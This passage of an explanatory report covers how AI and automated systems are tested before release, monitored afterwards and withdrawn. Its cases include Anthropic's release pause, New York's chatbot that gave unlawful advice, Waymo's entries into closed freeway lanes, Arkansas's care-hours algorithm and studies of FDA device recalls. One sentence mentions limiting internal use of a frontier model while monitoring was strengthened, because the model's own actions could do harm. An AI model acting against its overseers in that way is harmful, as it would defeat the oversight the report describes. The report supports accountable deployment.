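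Some news coverage conflated the release pause with a second decision in the same essay, to delay the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the training delay was meant to meet a higher standard of safety and denied that any particular incident had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The release pause lasts until the filters improve, while training can start in January if the company is satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

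By Amodei's account, Anthropic paused the release because its filters fell short of the company's standard, which is how a launch-blocking evaluation should work. But the passage CyberScoop quotes gives neither the standard nor the filters' results, so an outsider can't tell whether the pause will end because the filters got better or because Anthropic lowered the standard. The word "improve" is also ambiguous, because it could mean catching more attackers or blocking fewer legitimate security researchers. A useful standard would set a limit on both kinds of error.

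During a pause on general release, the company can also use the models itself. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was heavily using a system called Model 2 for coding and other work and had no plans to release it. Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but the model's own actions could still cause harm. Amodei seems to accept this, because he reported that Anthropic had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

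The essay drew plenty of criticism, much of it about the other measures. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about a plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Neither objection counts against the release pause, which is meant to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them and can do so without slowing research.

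Other critics doubt the company's judgement more generally. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Anthropic was then leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it strong reasons to keep releasing models.

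Those reasons apply to any company that decides on its own launches. But after Anthropic announced the pause, its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have admired the caution, or expected it to make little difference to revenue. A pause that lost the company customers for six months would test its resolve more.

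Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases, under a defined procedure that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports giving it that power, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so immature. He is probably right, but these calls need not be secret. A company could start by recording its standard for release where somebody outside the company can see it.

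Anthropic could do this without waiting for a law. It might have a good reason to keep the details of its filters private, because attackers could use them to find the gaps. But CyberScoop reports that it has already given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its own employees have. The company could give these evaluators the standard and the test results now, and let them announce before the releases resume whether the filters have met the standard.

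## Monitoring in use and deciding when to switch off

A system can pass every test before release and still go wrong afterwards because its users change, its developers alter it, or a rare fault appears. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring it after release and be ready to switch it off. Agreeing on how to do this is easier before the launch, when nobody has yet promised the public that the system works.

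### What to settle before release

An organisation should settle five things in writing. The table gives an invented example for a chatbot that answers business owners' questions about a city's laws.

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity watched | Share of wrong answers in a random sample of 100 a week |
| Who watches it | A lawyer in the small-business department, with authority to switch the chatbot off |
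| How people report errors | A button beside every answer, and a phone number for people who don't use the chatbot |
| Stop condition | More than 5 wrong answers in a weekly sample |
| Fallback | The city's web pages and a telephone line |

The city could more easily count visitors or the share who liked their answer, but neither figure would show whether people had believed a wrong answer.

Error reports also miss mistakes that don't bother the people who see them. If a system wrongly tells a restaurant owner that he can keep part of his waiters' tips, he has no reason to complain, and the waiters never see the answer. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020 because staff complained about too many alarms, but only a study of patients' records showed how many cases the model was missing.

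A stop condition is a result, written down before release, at which the organisation switches the system off. It needs a number, because a promise to act on "serious problems" leaves people to argue about what is serious while the system keeps running.

The fallback is whatever takes over when a system is switched off. For software, it can be the previous version, which let OpenAI undo its GPT-4o update in about a day. A fallback that depends on people is harder to keep. If a city dismisses its telephone staff once the chatbot is running, a year later it may have nobody left to answer the questions.

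### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages for businesses, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

Officials knew that a wrong answer could do damage. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, cited an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said, adding that the city could not lose people's trust "even one time". Such a strict standard protects people only if someone checks the answers.

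On 29 March, The Markup and THE CITY, a local newsroom, published an investigation showing that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. The following week, Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported more wrong answers. The table combines the wrong answers from both reports.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business take a cut of its workers' tips? | Yes | No |
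| Can a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Can a landlord turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare circumstances |
| Can an employer fire somebody for complaining about sexual harassment? | Yes | No |
| Do businesses have to compost? | No | Yes |

The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong. When asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, it answered yes, with advice to assess the damage and inform the customers.

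Many of these mistakes favoured the business owner at the expense of workers or tenants, so user complaints would have been a poor way to find them.

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. The city labeled it more prominently as a beta product, still under test, and told visitors to check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

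The warnings also undid much of the chatbot's purpose, since shopkeepers who obey them still have to look up each answer on the city's web pages. Nor do the warnings protect shopkeepers who ignore them.

City officials later improved some of the chatbot's answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions it would take. Adams promised "the best chatbot system on the globe", but in the remarks that reporters quoted, he gave no deadline for improving the answers and no error rate at which the city would withdraw it.

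Adams's defence was that developers always let users find the problems. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible". The faults concerned tips, cash and the minimum wage, which are among the first things anyone would think to ask about. His defence would have been reasonable if the faults had been rare or strange ones that no tester could have foreseen.

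The chatbot stayed up until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, looked for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' findings and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, some 22 months after the first investigation. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, but the cost of maintaining it wasn't known, so it is unclear how much money the city saved.

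The chatbot's page now directs visitors to the city's main website. Much of the information there was already online when the chatbot launched, so the city always had a usable fallback. Switching the chatbot off in April 2024 would have inconvenienced people who preferred asking questions to searching, but it would have left nobody without help.

### The test the city could have run

The city could have found these errors before launch. For example, its staff could have written 100 questions that businesses often ask and that the law clearly answers, put each to the chatbot five times, and had a lawyer mark the replies. At two minutes each, marking all 500 replies would have taken about 17 hours.

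Repeating a question matters because a chatbot's answers can vary. A tenants' lawyer asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and got a firm no. When The Markup asked it the same question twice, both replies differed drastically from that answer. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly 30 percent of the time, asking once has a 30 percent chance of exposing the fault, and asking five times has an 83 percent chance.

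The same test could have served as monitoring. Each week the lawyer could have marked a new random sample of real answers, which would have shown whether the chatbot was getting better, as Adams said it would. Repeating the reporters' questions would have made the progress look better than it was, because developers who had read about a wrong answer on tips could correct it without improving any others.

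Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city closely curated its chatbots' content and did not use large language models. Such chatbots can handle fewer questions, but they are easier to check because a lawyer can read all their possible answers before release.

### When the system changes

A scripted chatbot is easier to check only while it stays scripted. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down its chatbot Tessa after it gave users harmful diet advice. Researchers had studied a scripted version of Tessa in a randomised trial, which is stronger evidence than most chatbots have. But the vendor later altered the program, so the trial's result no longer applied to the chatbot people were using.

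An altered system that keeps its old name can look better tested than it is, because the trial covered an earlier version. The organisation should record which version each test covered, and its contract should forbid the vendor from changing the system without the organisation's agreement. The organisation should keep using the old version until the new one has passed testing.

The amount of retesting after a change should depend on what the change could affect. Repeating a randomised trial after every small correction would be wasteful and might discourage people from fixing faults. If the vendor corrects a phone number in one scripted message, somebody can check the change by reading the message. But nobody can read every reply in advance once the vendor lets software compose them, so the charity then has to test the chatbot almost as if it were new.

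For an eating-disorder service, clinicians could write several hundred messages in which people ask about calories, weighing themselves or losing weight, then mark the system's replies. Even if none of 300 replies were harmful, by the rule for small tests given earlier, the true rate of harmful replies could still be one in 100. A charity that serves people with eating disorders might reasonably decide that this is too many and keep the script.

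New York also needed to retest its chatbot after repairing it. Restricting which questions a chatbot accepts could prevent some dangerous answers, but it could also block safe questions that the old version handled well.

### Waymo's freeways

Good overall results can hide a dangerous fault in one situation. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 841 (82 percent) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

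Over the same year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator. The other rows come from press accounts of a later recall and from the California order.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes | What followed |
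|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere |

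According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, none of the autumn entries caused a collision or an injury. Crash statistics therefore could not reveal the problem, because they leave out cars that drive past road workers at speed without crashing.

A few more injuries would hardly have changed the result either. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. If one in ten of the 24 entries in the table had involved an injury, the total would have risen by two or three, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82 percent. The human figures also leave out freeways, so the comparison was not designed to show whether Waymo's cars are safer there.

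Waymo's internal monitoring worked in the spring. Its Field Safety Committee met the day after the May entries and restricted freeway driving until engineers found the cause. They concluded that the software had failed to recognise construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The updated software was meant to recognise the zones better and slow the cars near them. According to Waymo's filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July, perhaps because Waymo reopened freeways to passengers in stages.

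Waymo responded less firmly in the autumn. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Waymo updated its software the same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones.

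A stop condition written in June could have prevented those last three entries. For example, Waymo could have decided to take its cars off freeways after two entries within 30 days, and to keep them off until it had tested a new fix. The Burlingame closure alone would have met this condition on 5 November. Such a strict rule seems reasonable even though nobody had been hurt, because the entries repeated a fault that the company believed it had already fixed, which is a good reason to distrust the next quick fix.

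On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesman called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). He also stressed that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). To get the order lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

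Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, the other cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the second problem with new software. As of 30 November, its only remedy for the first was to keep the cars off freeways, and the DMV had given no date for a decision.

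Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, where they make over half a million trips a week. The company also continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

### How readily to switch off

Keeping the city service open was sensible, because switching everything off could have led to more injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. If passengers had travelled in ordinary cars instead, every million miles would have brought about three more injury crashes, on the company's figures. Barring the cars from freeways mostly means longer journeys. (It may add a little risk as well, since the longer route has more junctions and pedestrians.)

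The general calculation is simple, though its inputs are uncertain. Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real. Let H be the harm that a week's shutdown would prevent if the fault is real, after subtracting any harm done by the fallback. Let C be the harm that the shutdown would do if the system is in fact sound. Switching off is the better choice if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

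p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a week of bad legal advice would do 20 times as much harm as a week without the chatbot, the city should switch it off once there is a 5 percent chance that the fault is real. In New York the reporters had already shown that the fault was real, so the case for switching it off was clear. The choice is harder for a hospital with a sepsis warning system. If shutting down a working warning system for a week would do as much harm as leaving a faulty one running, the hospital should leave the system on until a fault is more likely than not.

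Whether to switch a system off depends on how well the fallback works, so the organisation has to measure the fallback too, as Amsterdam did when it checked its caseworkers for bias. Without that measurement, an organisation may switch off a useful system because it assumes its old process was safe, or keep a harmful one because it assumes the old process was worse.

A careless stop condition can also shut down a good system by chance. Under the invented rule from the start of this section, the city switches its chatbot off if more than 5 answers in a weekly sample of 100 are wrong. A chatbot that is wrong 2 percent of the time has about a 1.6 percent chance of exceeding that limit in any one week, but about a 56 percent chance of exceeding it at least once in a year.

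The city can avoid most of these false alarms by marking a second sample before it acts. If a weekly sample fails, the lawyer marks another 300 answers within two days, and the city switches the chatbot off if more than 15 of those are wrong. The good chatbot would then have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being shut down during the year. A chatbot that is wrong 10 percent of the time would still have about a 94 percent chance of failing in the first week, and would almost certainly fail the second sample. For faults that could kill somebody, two more days may be too long to wait, and it is safer to switch the system off first and mark the second sample afterwards.

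Waiting for outsiders to find the fault takes far longer. New York's chatbot had been running for about five months when the reporters published their findings. They could test it only because anyone could type in a question, just as drivers could film a robotaxi on a freeway. Outsiders can't check a system used inside a welfare office or a hospital this way, and such systems are often the ones that most need internal monitoring. Lighthouse Reports published its findings on Rotterdam's model only after the city had stopped using it.

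An organisation also needs a condition for switching the system back on, and Waymo's summer update shows how hard it is to choose a good one. Counting how many closures the cars encounter and how many they enter would be better than counting miles driven, because most freeway miles have no roadworks. By the same rule for small tests, showing that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures would take about 3,000 in a row without an entry. If a specialist had to take the wheel to prevent an entry, that would count as an entry. The closures would also have to differ in location, layout and lighting, since three cars entered the same one at Burlingame.

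## How systems are withdrawn, and whether missing tests predict it

Three groups of researchers have collected cases of withdrawn systems and counted the reasons. Their work shows fairly well how withdrawals happen, but it is less useful for finding out whether untested systems are more likely to be withdrawn. The best evidence on that comes from recalls of medical devices.

### Three collections of cases

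Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and found 61 cases. Governments had stopped 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that apparently came before any use.

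Most systems had more than one reason for ending, so the counts below add up to 147.

| Reason | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency was worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Intervention by politicians | 8 |
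| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company stopped offering the system | 3 |

Agencies' own doubts are the most common reason for withdrawal, but this is weak evidence that governments usually catch bad systems themselves. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and a government review or legal challenge had helped to end 18. The 19 cases counted as "legal action" include nine bans passed by city councils. The other 10 were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded.

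Systems can run for similar lengths of time before withdrawal for very different reasons. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried out PRECOBS, a crime-prediction program, for four years, commissioned an independent review and decided not to continue. Australia used its automated welfare debt system, known as robodebt, for nearly as long. The system sent thousands of incorrect debt notices, and the government kept using it through critical reviews, news coverage and court cases.

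Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended in withdrawal. They searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted activists and academics, and deliberately looked beyond the United States and Europe. They preferred cases with plenty of public documents, and stopped adding cases once they were learning nothing new from them. This is a sensible way to choose cases for studying how campaigns unfold, but the 24 out of 40 can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed in general.

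Chappidi and Singh started with 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. They picked out 143 in which the owner's response included a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped", then discarded 52 that did not involve AI or in which the owner had kept the system. Of the remaining 91 systems, 77 (85 percent) ended after deployment.

Their text and their summary table give different counts for several of the reasons, so the table below shows both. It also shows the reasons for the 12 abandoned projects in their survey of practitioners. (The survey's other five cases were the projects that went ahead against the respondent's judgement.)

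| Reason | Incidents, in the text | Incidents, in the summary table | Abandoned survey projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Objections from users, critics or others | 48 | 45 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, including poor performance | 26 | 23 | 11 |
| Priorities and dynamics inside the organisation | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4 | 4 | 6 |
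| Total cases | 91 | 91 | 12 |

The text attributes 23 of the 26 development cases to poor performance. The summary table gives 23 for the whole category, so one of these figures may be an error. Either way, poor performance contributed to at most about a quarter of the incidents, while 11 of the 12 survey respondents mentioned problems in development.

This doesn't mean public systems work better than private projects. Journalists write about people harmed by a system, while practitioners remember the data they couldn't get. A welfare model that wrongly flags immigrants is both inaccurate and unfair, and a newspaper will probably lead with the unfairness. New York's MyCity chatbot could be classified under performance because its answers were wrong, media pressure because reporters exposed it, or cost because the mayor needed savings.

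The survey projects also ended much earlier. Only one respondent said the organisation gave up at deployment. Twelve cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that many projects end inside organisations for mundane reasons and never appear in an incident database.

### Three years in Arkansas

Johnson and colleagues found that campaigns against an algorithm tend to go through six phases, though not always in order:

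- Discovery: people learn that the system exists, or that it does harm.
- Diagnosis: critics gather evidence about how it behaves.
- Dissemination: they publicise what they have found.
- Dialogue: the owner responds, in court, in the press or online.
- Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides what to do.
- Death: the owner shuts the system down and deals, or fails to deal, with the people it affected.

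One of their cases is an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. Under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, the state pays for carers who help with tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. Nurses set the hours until January 2016, when the state began using a system called RUGs instead, in a programme that served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). RUGs was a set of rules written by experts, with no machine learning. A nurse typed in answers about a person's condition, and the software used about 60 of them to place the person in a category with a set number of hours.

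Most people learned of the algorithm when a visiting nurse told them that their hours of care would fall. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who fought the system, reports that around half of those on the programme faced cuts. Nurses couldn't explain the reductions. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* records that senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm. Both accounts come from the side that sued the state.

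The errors were found largely through a federal court case. A designer of the algorithm agreed to work out one plaintiff's category from her assessment, and the state's lawyer then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The software company had installed a version that ignored diabetes, which disadvantaged about 19 percent of beneficiaries. The designer considered that version defensible, and New York used it too, but the department had evidently not noticed which version it was running. A separate coding mistake in how the software handled cerebral palsy, which the company did admit, gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, in most cases too few.

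The department could have found both problems before launch. It had past assessments and the hours that nurses had set, so it could have run the software on a year's worth and checked whose hours rose or fell. It could also have asked someone to work out a few dozen cases by hand. Picking a few people with each major diagnosis would have been safer than choosing cases at random. If the cerebral palsy mistake affected 300 of the 8,800 people, a random sample of 30 would have had about a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

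Appeals were a poor substitute for testing. At one point, 196 people had appealed against cuts to their hours and nine had won. People struggle to argue that software has miscalculated their hours when nobody can show them the calculation.

Meanwhile, the campaigners held workshops, streamed explanations online and helped a television journalist make a three-part series. In January 2017, seven beneficiaries sued in a state court, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Within two weeks a judge barred the department from cutting their hours, but the order protected only those seven people. On 14 May 2018, the judge barred the department from using the algorithm for any beneficiary.

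According to the timeline in the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the court found that the department had not given proper public notice of the change, and barred it from using the algorithm until it did. The judge did not rule that the algorithm was inaccurate, and its accuracy would not have changed the outcome.

The department got an emergency rule through the legislature. Within days, the judge issued a second order and called the department's lawyers in to explain why they should not be held in contempt. The state's Supreme Court later overturned a contempt order. In a dissent quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*, the chief justice wrote that the department appeared to have got around the ruling "by running to the legislature".

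The department also could not go back to having nurses set hours, as they had for years. A federal official told it that the government had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The legislature eventually told the department to replace the algorithm, which remained in use until the end of 2018, about three years after the department started using it.

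Johnson and colleagues found that withdrawals through the courts took much longer than others, often several years. In a similar case in Idaho, the beneficiaries' lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts. By contrast, Oregon decided to drop an algorithm for screening child-welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. Consumer products also tended to be withdrawn faster than systems that organisations use on other people. Anyone can post a chatbot's bad answer online, but a person who loses care hours sees only their own result and may not know that software produced it.

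### Whether untested devices fail more often

None of the counts in the three collections shows whether anybody had tested the systems before using them. They also lack a comparison group. Finding that 60 percent of withdrawn systems were untested would not show that missing tests predict withdrawal if 60 percent of all systems were also untested.

Medical devices are easier to study because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes both a list of the AI devices it has authorised and a database of recalls. Nearly all of these devices reached the market by a route that doesn't require new tests on patients, so the list includes devices with and without clinical testing.

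Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 devices and found recalls for 60 of them. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, since a device can be recalled more than once, and 43 percent of these events came within a year of the device's clearance. About 97 percent of all 950 devices got through their first year without a recall.

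Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall as devices with reported validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds are the probability of a recall divided by the probability of no recall. If manufacturers recall 3 percent of devices with reported validation, the odds for those devices are 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 2.8 gives odds of 0.087 for the other devices, which is a probability of about 8 percent. When recalls are this rare, 2.8 times the odds means a recall is a little under three times as likely.

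The second study seems much less conclusive. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They reported a hazard ratio of 1.39, which means a 39 percent higher rate of recall. A hazard ratio compares recall rates among devices not yet recalled, so it accounts for how long each device has been on the market. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference (a ratio of 1) and also with a threefold higher rate.

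Ren and colleagues still list this among the factors that raise the risk, because they required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1, which is a low standard for a claim that might influence regulation. The ratio of 1.39 also applies to devices with missing information about a clinical study, not to devices known to have had none. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, their model predicts a 3.7 percent chance of recall within a year if it had a study, 4.9 percent if it had none and 5.4 percent if the information was missing. The intervals around these three figures overlap almost entirely.

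The raw figures, before any statistical adjustment, look quite different:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The odds ratio for devices with no study, compared with those that had one, is about 3.2. Lee and colleagues found 2.8, so the two datasets largely agree. Odds ratios and hazard ratios are also similar when events are rare, so the choice of measure can't explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from what each team adjusted for.

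Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Ren and colleagues considered more than 30 variables, including whether the device was software alone or came with hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of devices with hardware and 2.1 percent of those without. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, recalls caused by faulty cables and sensors would appear in the raw figures to result from missing studies. The odds ratio of 2.8 could be too high for this reason.

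The hazard ratio of 1.39 could equally be too low. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after the device went on sale. If a company skips testing and the device gives wrong readings, hospitals may report them and the company may then issue a recall. In that case, the reports are part of how the missing test led to the recall, so adjusting for them removes some of the effect the study was meant to measure. The statistical method also moves hazard ratios for weak effects towards 1, which helps prevent false positives but makes modest real effects look smaller.

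The two studies also both start from the FDA's list, so they don't independently confirm each other. A third, *PROACTIVE-AI*, found that the number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the best predictor of recall, but it used Lee and colleagues' dataset.

Whether a company reported a study is also only a rough measure of how well it tested its device. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of the data on the 903 devices, details of the study's design were available for only four of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study. Some of the "tested" devices may therefore have had very little testing, which would make real testing look less useful than it is. But companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways, which forcing them to run a study would not fix.

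Devices without a reported study probably have more recalls than devices with one, but it is much less certain how many of those recalls a study would have prevented.

A recall is usually not a withdrawal. In the United States, the term also covers corrections, such as a software update or new instructions, after which the device stays in use. Ren and colleagues found that few of the devices had been formally taken off the market. The studies therefore show how often manufacturers had to correct a problem, but a hospital can't treat the figures as the chance that an untested product will be withdrawn.

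Someone also has to notice a fault before a recall can happen. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but had 92 percent of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Other possible explanations are that publicly traded companies sell more units, so more people can spot a fault, or that they keep better records of complaints.

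### What the records miss

A withdrawn system appears on a list only if someone found a reason to end it and someone made the withdrawal public. An organisation that tests its systems is more likely to find a reason, so any list of withdrawn systems can overrepresent those that were tested. Amsterdam's welfare model is recorded as a failure because the city measured its results and published them.

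A list of withdrawals can make testing look harmful even when untested systems are more likely to be faulty. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tested systems have a serious fault, and 200 of 1,000 untested systems do. The owners of the tested systems keep measuring them, and find and withdraw 80 of the 100 faulty ones. The owners of the untested systems find and withdraw only 60 of their 200. The list would then contain 80 tested systems and 60 untested ones, although the untested systems were twice as likely to be faulty and 140 of the faulty ones are still running.

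The bias can also go the other way, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Reporters have good reason to investigate systems that nobody has checked, and a story about an untested algorithm is easier to publish than one about a careful pilot that was dropped. Lists of withdrawals that come mostly from the news will therefore contain too large a share of untested systems.

Quiet cancellations are also missing from the evidence. A hospital that lets a contract lapse because nurses ignored the alerts has no reason to announce it. Redden and colleagues chose to study what was easy to find in public, partly to show how little that was. Johnson and colleagues searched in English and probably missed cases elsewhere. The 91 withdrawals that Chappidi and Singh identified were only 4 percent of the entries in the database, but organisations may also have withdrawn some of the criticised systems in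 the other 96 percent, because a volunteer who adds an incident may not return to record that the owner later switched the system off.

### How withdrawn systems return

Chappidi and Singh excluded many apparent withdrawals because the system had come back, sometimes in another place or with one feature removed. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, dropped facial analysis but kept selling the rest of the product. Several practitioners in the survey also expected to return to their abandoned projects if they had more time, staff or partners.

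A product can also continue under a new name. According to Johnson and colleagues, PredPol renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police dropped its software, and replaced a slogan about predictive policing with "Data-Driven Community Policing". SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and has kept versions of the crime-prediction software going. A police department that looks up SoundThinking's record may not find the test of Geolitica's predictions in Plainfield, where fewer than one in 200 matched a reported crime.

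Arkansas replaced the algorithm with a system that also used algorithms, though simpler ones. The new system found 30 percent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to the later part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Three of them sued in 2019 over lost or reduced care, and the state settled for $460,000 (Albarado, 2023, *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*). Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022) makes clear that the plaintiffs lost their care when the state switched to the new system. Johnson and colleagues attribute the settlement to the first algorithm, an easy mistake that hides the fact that the state had serious trouble with two systems in a row.

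In 2025 Nebraska introduced an assessment tool from interRAI, the research organisation that designed the Arkansas algorithm. Nearly 600 people with disabilities had their funding cut, according to the Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. In May 2026 one of them sued, arguing that his condition had not improved (Legal Aid of Nebraska, *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state*, 2026).

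Nebraska's system differs from Arkansas's. Nebraska uses its tool for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, and nearly half of American states use interRAI's tools. The change came alongside an effort to clear a long waiting list, and 717 more people have gained access to services since. Cuts alone don't prove that a tool is wrong, because the old assessments may have given some people too much support and others too little. But Nebraska could have learned from Arkansas to check, before any cuts took effect, whether people whose condition had not changed were losing support.

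A withdrawn system can also come back improved. Epic's revised sepsis model did better than the original at all four health systems that tested both. The next buyer needs to know whether the supplier fixed the fault that led to the first version's withdrawal, and can find out only if someone recorded what the fault was.

Even when a system stays off, its owner often does not reconsider the decisions already made with it, as in most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied. Employers, for example, did not go back over the CVs that software had rejected. England's 2020 exam grades were an exception, and so was Idaho, where a settlement guaranteed people their original care budgets. Reviewing old decisions takes work, but it can show how often the system was wrong.

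### What to write down

Redden and colleagues suggest asking at what stage a system ended, how long it kept running after people raised concerns, and what it took to stop it. Chappidi and Singh want organisations to set out the conditions under which they would return to an abandoned project. A useful record would add the tests and their results, the exact version, and what took the system's place. For the first Arkansas algorithm it might look like this:

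| What to record | Entry for Arkansas |
|---|---|
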